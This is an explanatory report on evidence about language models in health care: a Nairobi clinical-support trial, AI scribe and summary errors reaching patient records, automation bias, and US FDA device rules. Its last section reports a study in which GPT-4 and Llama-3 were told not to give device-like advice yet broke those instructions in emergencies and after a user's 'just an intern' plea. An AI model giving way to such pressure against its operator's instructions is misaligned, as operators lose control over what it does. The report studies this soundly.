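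Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of their visits in which its first output was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

It's less clear whether patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, each group would need about:

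n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.043 × 0.957 + 0.038 × 0.962) / (0.043 − 0.038)² ≈ 24,400

That is nearly 49,000 patients in total, more than the study would have had even if all its patients had answered the call. It would actually need more, because Penda allocated the tool by clinician and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so even a useful tool can have little visible effect on recovery.

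The reviewing doctors judged errors from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, could therefore reflect better documentation of the same care. Better documentation is less likely to explain the fall in treatment errors, since a wrong prescription looks wrong however well the clinician documents it.

The study was also not independent, because its authors include staff of Penda, which built the tool, and OpenAI, which supplied the model. But the reviewers were outside doctors, and their assessments showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assessed the visits instead, the reduction was 22%.

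### Compared with testing a sepsis model

The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model used ordinary hospital stays, so it could measure how often alarms were false in practice. A vignette study can't do this for a chatbot, because the testers decide how many emergencies to include. But vignettes let testers present a rare emergency without waiting for one, change a single detail, and try dangerous cases without putting anyone at risk.

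Testing a consumer chatbot the way Michigan tested Epic's model would require both the conversations, which the company holds, and the medical outcomes, most of which hospitals hold. Ramaswamy and colleagues told their editors that they had no data on how people used ChatGPT Health. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls performance in real triage the "litmus test", and he thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

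Results for language models also go out of date sooner. Years later, many hospitals were still using the version of the Epic model that Michigan had tested. The Mount Sinai team ran its main tests over three days in January 2026, and warned that its extra tests on 27 January might already have reached a different build. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that by June the free default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI rated as comparable to its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. OpenAI began releasing the health feature to US users generally on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Most of them therefore got it months after the tests, probably with a different model behind it.

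A newer model isn't reliably better at a given task, so an older model's result can't be assumed to be a minimum for its successor. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from four families. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, but fell by 2.7 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for Claude Sonnet. The number of emergencies they recognised changed by only one or two in either direction.

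Outside researchers may also become unable to repeat a test. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August to fill in missing responses from March, the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. By contrast, researchers could still run the original Epic model when they tested its successor.

The same model's results in one setting may not hold in another. GPT-4o was one of the models that failed to help the public in the Oxford study, and it also powered AI Consult in Nairobi, where it received a clinician's notes and instructions containing Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of what deserved a red warning. Instructions alone can greatly affect a model's score. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90% in a single run, compared with 74% to 87% in the four formats of their main experiment.

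Penda also had to work out when the warnings should appear and how to get clinicians to use them. An earlier version waited for the clinician to press a button, reached only about 60% of visits, and often gave correct advice that clinicians ignored. In tests of the new version, acknowledging one red warning could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, which Penda had to fix before the tool was usable. The benefit grew after managers began encouraging staff to use it. A hospital that wanted the same benefit would have to add its own guidelines to the tool, adjust the warnings to its own staff, and measure errors again.

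## What has gone wrong when language models handle health records?

In Nairobi, AI Consult commented on notes that clinicians had written. Many other tools write part of the record, by turning a consultation into a visit note, condensing a patient's history, or drafting a reply to a patient's message. A mistake in this text can mislead people who read it months later and have no reason to doubt it. The main safeguard is usually that staff are expected to check the text before signing, filing or sending it.

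### Transcripts and visit notes

An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Typically, one model transcribes the speech and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, so errors can enter at either step.

AI scribes can introduce errors at the first step, when they transcribe speech. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, generates text piece by piece, as a language model does, so it can add fluent words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported invented phrases in about 1% of transcriptions tested in 2023. Koenecke judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024). The only sure way to find such an error is to compare the transcript with the recording,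 because the invented words don't look odd to a doctor who reads the transcript alone. Newer speech models may invent less, so the 1% is not an estimate for today's scribes.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes as complete products. They ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through the scribes in June and August 2026. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. The 618 findings that remained were in 177 notes (31.3%).

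Some of the errors could change treatment. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. After a telephone call in which the doctor said an examination was impossible, the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

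The total is probably inflated because the scribes had no access to patient records. They made up names, sexes and dates, where a hospital's software might have supplied the real ones. Without those errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

The instructions given to the checking models mattered far more. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, and the 31.3% figure comes from the strict end. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings they reviewed to be real errors. Fox and colleagues concede that clinicians asked to check a flagged error may tend to agree with it.

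The unit of counting also matters. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues, who have ties to a scribe maker, in which 50 doctors found invented content in only 1.47% of 12,999 sentences written by a language model. That seems far lower than one note in three. But if a note has 25 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one invention is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%

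A buyer who sees an error rate of 1.5% in a brochure therefore needs to ask whether it refers to sentences or notes.

Evidence from real clinics roughly matches the laboratory result on omissions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in July and August 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes they studied.

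Doctors' notes contain errors too, so the fairest test compares AI and human notes on the same visits. The US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 people. HealthDay reports that raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a case of back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The recordings were fairly hard to transcribe, since two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The people may also have taken more care than a doctor does at the end of a full clinic. Fox and colleagues point out that when researchers had 220 emergency notes rated twice on a version of the same scale, the two sets of scores barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect).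 Still, inconsistent raters alone can't easily explain a gap of more than 20 points.

A study by a scribe vendor, also cited by Fox and colleagues, found a smaller difference. Reviewers reported invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits.

### Scribe errors that reached patients

The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses 27 different AI scribes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result, so the patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed,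 and a fourth left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that a patient who had agreed to AI transcription later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter.

Patients often found these errors by reading their own letters or records, after the clinician had missed them or had not checked. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, so it can't show how common such errors are. One respondent recognised a wrong diagnosis only because they worked in healthcare.

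Ontario had a chance to catch errors before any doctor used the products. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to assess the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) sets out the results for the 20 scribes that the agency went on to approve:

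| Problem in the test notes | Scribes affected |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

Because every scribe processed the same recordings, one unclear drug name could account for many of the twelve drug errors. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they revealed serious faults. These faults hardly affected the approval decision because accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a scribe could get zero and still be approved. Vendors also produced the notes without evaluators watching, and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

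The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had come up in testing and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). But the province did not require the software to make doctors confirm they had checked a note. Supply Ontario has since agreed to explore such a requirement and to set minimum scores in future purchases, but it rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

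### Summaries

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These are the same rate written in two ways. (A hallucination is content that a model invents.)

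The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and concluded that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The two sides settled on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, so the dispute ended without an agreed figure.

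By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries would require experts to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working for a year. Defining "severe" very narrowly would lower the rate but wouldn't reduce the number of summaries to review.

No outside reviewer checked this evidence before hospitals relied on the claim. Even without technical knowledge, a hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had reviewed, who reviewed them, and what counted as severe.

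In Britain, a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the likely cause to a summary in his record by Annie, a tool made by Anima Health. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The false summary stayed in his record even though someone had noticed the mistake.

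The error came to light when a nurse taking a routine blood sample asked the patient about his diabetes, and the two of them looked through his notes. An NHS representative said that a staff member had spotted the mistake earlier and begun to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The NHS called this a one-off human error. That explains how the summary got into the record but not why the tool produced it, and another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software writes completely inaccurate summaries. The practice relied on one person to catch everything, when a simple automatic check of the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals would have stopped this summary.

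### Drafted replies to patients

Some record systems now draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. The doctor can edit the draft, send it as it is or write a new one.

Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested GPT-4's answers to 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists judged answers without knowing whether GPT-4 or a doctor had written them. They considered 82.1% of GPT-4's answers safe and 58.3% fit to send without changes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham*. In about a third of cases they took GPT-4's answer for a doctor's, so style was a poor guide to which drafts needed careful review. The study measured what could happen if nobody edited the drafts. No patient received them, so it did not measure how often patients come to harm.

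An accurate draft can also breach a patient's confidentiality. Parents often write from a teenager's account, and a reply could reveal something the teenager told the doctor in confidence. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When someone else had written on the patient's behalf, the model correctly identified that person 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. Even at that rate, a large children's hospital that sent thousands of unedited replies could expect some breaches.

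Dartmouth researchers compared AI-drafted replies to patients with what doctors would write, using 146,000 real conversations between primary care doctors and more than 10,000 patients. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and left out follow-up questions. The missing questions may be the most serious fault. If a patient writes that a new tablet makes her dizzy, the doctor may need to ask whether she has fainted before giving any advice. One of the researchers says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that he doesn't foresee a time when software could answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

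### Do clinicians catch the errors?

A doctor can check a visit note against a fresh memory of the conversation, but checking a summary properly requires reading the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Omissions are especially hard to notice. They made up 54% to 86% of the errors in four earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found them in all six products it tested.

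The clearest numbers on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

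| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The real damage is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because good suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice helped a great deal. The review also notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. If this applies to records work, clinicians should be worst at catching errors in summaries of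 long, complicated histories.

Neither experiment involved reading a note, and the radiologists did not use a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial with a language model, in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. Fluent prose may cause a stronger bias than a bare suggestion does, but this is still a guess.

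Fox and colleagues describe some direct evidence about AI notes, from a vendor's study of 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed about three-quarters of the errors, or the software may have flagged many that didn't matter. Probably both happened, but the study can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

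Results from ordinary care are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped patients prepare to see a specialist. The researchers trained software to tell apart the notes of doctors whose patients had and had not used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. The doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ detectably either, so there was no sign that the doctors copied the model's assessments. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

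Clinicians also heavily edit AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that in real use, few clinicians adopted them and nearly all drafts needed changes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used the drafts at an overall rate of 19.4%. The rate rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the model's instructions. Low use limits the harm from bad drafts, but it doesn't show that staff catch medical errors, because they may have ignored a draft only for being too long.

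Review seems to work best when the reviewer has a specific task. The physicians in the 2024 scribe pilot used a form that listed four types of error, and they found many errors. The clinicians at Duke who discovered the wrong dose totals were evaluating that one task. A doctor signing the twentieth note of the day has no such specific task. If 31% of drafts contained an error and doctors corrected half of those, about 16% of signed notes would still contain one. The one-half figure is arbitrary, and the makers and buyers of scribes would need to measure the real figure before they could claim to know how well a doctor's signature protects against errors.

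### How errors spread through the record

Sometimes the reviewer cannot catch an error because they heard the same wrong information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note, and the other repeated 12.

When the interpreter misreported what the patient had said, the scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the ten errors. When the interpreter misreported the clinician, they repeated only 3 and 2 of ten, probably because the scribes could also hear the clinician's own words. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would sign a note that misreports the patient in good faith, since it matches everything the doctor understood.

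Once an error is in the record, staff can copy it forward with the rest of the old text. Language models can also carry it into new summaries, as they did with the planted diagnoses in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A later doctor could then find the same false diagnosis in a visit note, a summary and a letter, and mistake them for three separate confirmations.

Errors in coded entries can affect patients even if nobody reads them. Anima's tool suggests codes as well as summaries, and health services use coded diagnoses to decide whom to invite for screening. That would explain how a false history of diabetes led to an appointment letter, though Nolan could only presume the link. Correcting the original entry doesn't change letters or copies already sent elsewhere. Healthwatch England warns that errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't notice them, and many patients never read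 their notes.

### Harm to patients

None of the reports from real care describes a confirmed physical injury. The clearest harm is distress. The patient who noticed the wrong diagnosis told Healthwatch England that the experience was "very traumatising", even though staff eventually corrected the error.

Several other errors were near misses, including the swapped drug, the Prozac entry and the missing migraine prescription. They could have led to injury, but no injury has been reported. The man called for eye screening suffered little more than lost sleep, but his record also listed heart disease he didn't have and drugs he didn't take, which could have misled a doctor treating him in an emergency. The false aspirin allergy, the halved paracetamol dose, Ontario's wrong drugs and the unsafe replies to cancer patients are laboratory findings. They show the kinds of errors the tools can make,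 but no patient was exposed to them.

The lack of confirmed injuries is only mildly reassuring. A false allergy in the record might harm a patient years after the visit, in another hospital, where nobody would connect the injury with a scribe. The known cases were discovered mostly because a patient or nurse happened to ask a question.

### Benefits of the same tools

The benefits are easier to measure because most of them concern time. A study across nine NHS services in London found that scribes shortened appointments, increased interaction between doctors and patients, and let services see more people, according to Healthwatch England. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a UK survey from August 2025, 141 family doctors who used a scribe gave these answers:

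| Family doctors' experience | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Less time spent on documentation | 80% |
| Less mental effort | 70% |
| Notes better than their standard notes | 55% |
| Errors often or always | 32% |

Many of these doctors evidently think a tool that makes frequent errors can still be worth using. They may be right, since a doctor writing from memory at the end of the day also forgets things. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer errors than clinicians' own notes. But 14% of the users reported frequent errors with significant or critical implications, and doctors can only report the errors they notice.

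Drafted replies save less time. Researchers at New York University found that clinicians who used a draft answered about 7% faster, saving roughly 20 seconds per message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A clinician who spent an extra half-minute checking each draft against the patient's record would lose more time than the draft saved.

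## Which language-model uses does United States device law cover?

The FDA can demand evidence for software only if the software is a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of health software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exclusion most relevant to language models covers some software that advises clinicians.

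### The decision-support exclusion

Software falls outside the Act's definition of a device if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. For example, a hospital's language-model tool that reads a patient's record and suggests what could explain falling kidney function would have to meet all four to be excluded.

| Criterion | In plain words | The kidney tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitors | Passes if it reads only text and individual test results |
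| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines | Probably passes |
| Recommendations | It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Passes if it gives the doctor a list of possible causes |
| Independent review | The professional can check the basis for the advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Hardest to pass |

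The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria and which products it intends to oversee.

Whether software is a device depends partly on the form of its input data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software that analyses a scan is also a device, though using the radiologist's written report doesn't make it one. Many language models now accept images, so the maker of the kidney tool would have to decide what "the whole record" includes. If the tool is meant to interpret the patient's ultrasound, it is a device.

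The FDA takes "medical information about a patient" to mean what clinicians normally tell each other when they discuss a case. Notes and test results fit this definition. General medical information has to be independently verified, as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies are, but nobody has verified everything in a language model's training text. A tool that finds a kidney guideline and matches it to the patient therefore fits the FDA's description better than one that answers from training alone, even if their answers look the same.

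The recommendation must go to a health professional. If the tool sent the same list of causes to the patient, it would be a device. The FDA accepts lists of options, including ranked ones, as long as the software isn't meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

To allow doctors to review software's advice independently, the FDA recommends that makers explain its purpose, inputs, development, underlying data and results in clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. In one FDA example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Doctors have enough time and training to assess the advice, but the tool is still a device because they can't tell which entries it considered or which mattered most. Another example, a tool that ranks treatments for depression, doesn't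 allow independent review because its maker doesn't supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

The kidney tool could quote the abnormal results and link to a guideline, which would help. But the reasons a language model writes may not be how it reached its answer, and a company that builds on another firm's foundation model may not know what data the supplier used. As with a summary, a doctor would have to read the record to check the list for omissions.

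### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

In September 2022, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) describes two new conditions: the software must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment, and it must not support time-critical decisions. Even a risk score for a particular disease was too specific. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than to weigh a list, and that they have no time to consider other information in an emergency.

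The law firm objected that the statute refers only to "supporting or providing recommendations" and saw no clear reason why a risk score shouldn't count. Critics included the current chair of the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA published a revised version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

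| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the criteria on recommendations and on independent review | Fail the criterion on independent review |
| Radiology report text | Software may use the written report, but not to produce a specific diagnosis | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that drafts a summary of the radiologist's own findings, with a suggested diagnosis, for the radiologist to revise |
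| What the clinician must be able to review | A summary of the logic or methods, the data and the study results | The general approach, in as much detail as the user needs, plus the data and the study results |

The changes for single recommendations and report summaries are a matter of enforcement discretion, meaning that the software may still legally be a device but the FDA chooses not to apply the device requirements. The agency can reverse that choice without Congress, so a company relying on it has less security than one whose product meets all four criteria.

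There is a good argument for allowing single recommendations. If a guideline supports only one drug for a patient, adding two inferior drugs to produce a list makes the software worse. But evidence also supported the FDA's earlier worry, including the mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The policy also requires someone to decide that only one option is appropriate. The maker of a tool for one disease can settle this in advance with specialists, but a general-purpose language model would in effect make that decision each time it answered.

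Under the change for radiology reports, a language model may turn a radiologist's dictated findings into a draft conclusion, but software that analyzes an image such as an X-ray to produce the findings is still a device. This distinction is sensible because the radiologist has seen the image and can compare the draft with it. The draft can still omit or overstate a finding, and the FDA won't check how often that happens.

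In its revised wording on independent review, the FDA asks for less technical detail. The explanation must be enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation, and the FDA warns against information overload. Less detail probably makes the explanations more useful to a busy doctor. It also makes the criterion easier for a language-model company to meet, because the company can describe a general approach even when it can't trace how the model reached a particular answer.

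Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concludes that the new documents add some flexibility but aren't wholesale revisions. That seems right for software that analyses images or raises urgent alarms. The change is larger for a text-based tool that advises doctors, because suggesting a single diagnosis no longer automatically brings the product under FDA oversight.

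### Sepsis alerts

Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm was a device under the 2022 guidance and remains one. The FDA gives it as an example of a device, along with software that detects strokes. A nurse who has to act within minutes doesn't have time to review the basis for the alarm first. The same reasoning applies to a language model that monitors the notes all day and pages staff about possible sepsis, even if its alerts are well explained.

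This position came too late to influence the spread of Epic's original model. Ropes & Gray note that under the FDA's 2019 draft guidance, software that gave a risk score might have been exempt or benefited from enforcement discretion. The FDA took a firmer view only after the Michigan team had published its results. A premarket review would probably have required evidence of accuracy before hospitals adopted the model. But calling a product a device in non-binding guidance doesn't remove it from hospitals, because the FDA still has to act against a maker that hasn't sought clearance.

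The boundary is harder to apply to a tool that answers questions. Suppose a doctor asks the kidney tool what could explain a patient's fever and confusion, and it puts sepsis at the top of a ranked list. The maker might argue that this is an ordinary list of options for a doctor to consider. The FDA could reply that suspected sepsis is always urgent. The exclusion could therefore cover the tool's use for one question but not for the same doctor's next question.

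### Administrative software and scribes

The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software for health facilities, such as billing and scheduling systems. It also excludes much of the software that stores or displays health records. A language model that drafts appointment letters or checks insurance claims can fall under the administrative exclusion.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative-AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies are focusing on administrative work until the FDA explains what evidence it will require, because nobody wants to be "the guinea pig".

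AI scribes are the most important case for patients. Their makers generally present them as documentation tools that record what happened and leave medical decisions to the doctor. This distinction depends on the software's purpose and takes little account of the harm a mistake could do. The scribe that replaced ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug was only doing documentation, but the next doctor to read that note could act on the error. Summaries are in a similar position, since the FDA lists patient summaries and discharge papers among its examples of support that can fall outside the definition of a device.

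If a scribe's maker adds a feature that proposes a diagnosis or a drug nobody mentioned in the consultation, that feature is decision support and has to meet the four criteria. The FDA assesses the functions of a mixed product separately, so the note-writing function can remain unregulated while the agency reviews the advice. But the notes and the advice may appear in the same draft, and a doctor may not notice where one ends and the other begins.

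### Wellness products

Another part of the Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, says the agency doesn't intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or to enforce device rules if they are.

To qualify, a product must be low risk and intended only for general wellness. Its maker may make claims about sleep, fitness, stress or weight. The maker may also mention some chronic diseases, for example by saying that regular exercise may help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but may not claim that the product treats an anxiety disorder or diagnoses obesity.

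The 2026 version is less strict about products that estimate body measurements, such as blood pressure, without piercing the skin. These products may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but they may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. An app connected to a watch could suggest mentioning a week of unusual readings to a doctor, but it would lose its wellness status if it said that the user might have an irregular heart rhythm and should change a medicine. In an ordinary app, the developer can write the permitted message in advance, but if a language model writes the messages, the developer has to make sure that it never produces a prohibited one.

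The test for low risk doesn't suit language models. It depends on whether the product is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that could be dangerous without specific controls, such as the FDA's examples of lasers and radiation. A chatbot has none of these features, and the main way it can hurt someone is by giving bad advice. The restriction on claims is therefore almost the only thing keeping dangerous chatbots out of this category.

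MedTech Dive reports that in 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative-AI feature to its over-the-counter products. The feature analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it didn't need a premarket submission. The FDA warns that inclusion under its wellness policy doesn't mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

### Chatbots that disclaim diagnosis

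The decision-support exclusion doesn't cover consumer chatbots, because it applies only to advice for health professionals. The FDA says that software meets the definition of a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, although the agency may choose not to enforce the rules for some products.

Chatbot makers rely mainly on their statements about intended use to stay outside device law. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. As a result, a company that sells a narrow symptom checker may need FDA clearance, while a company whose chatbot answers the same questions and many more does not.

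A disclaimer alone shouldn't decide whether device law covers a product, because the product's design and distribution are also evidence of its intended use. When a company invites people to connect their medical records and ask about their test results, it arguably intends them to use the answers for medical decisions. The company can respond that explaining a result or preparing someone for an appointment is education. Both descriptions can be accurate for the same product, because users choose what to ask.

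Commercial chatbots are currently outside FDA oversight, according to MedTech Dive, and some of the patient advocates and researchers it interviewed want that to change. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Such a claim is much harder to describe as general information.

### Can instructions keep a model within the rules?

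A maker could try to stay outside device law by telling a general-purpose model not to behave like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, using versions from May and October 2024.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. They instructed it to support a professional's judgement, never replace it, and to avoid specific directives, especially in urgent cases. They then asked for advice about preventive care, followed by help with one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The final message was a plea from a user who was "just an intern" and didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, then repeated the whole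 experiment with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions.

| Responses with device-like advice | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Adding the examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke the rules somewhat less often with the examples, and Llama-3 broke them about twice as often. Each percentage comes from only 25 responses, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The zeros for preventive care don't count responses in which Llama-3, given instructions only, began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. This happened in one of five family medicine responses and three of five in psychiatry.

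It isn't clear that the models should have followed the rules. Someone standing beside a person in cardiac arrest needs to be told to call an ambulance and start CPR. A model that offered a balanced list of options instead would comply with the rules but serve the patient worse. Weissman and colleagues point out that there is no regulatory category for software that helps bystanders, even though the public is encouraged to give some emergency treatments.

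They also judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of selected recommendations, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat an allergic reaction or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

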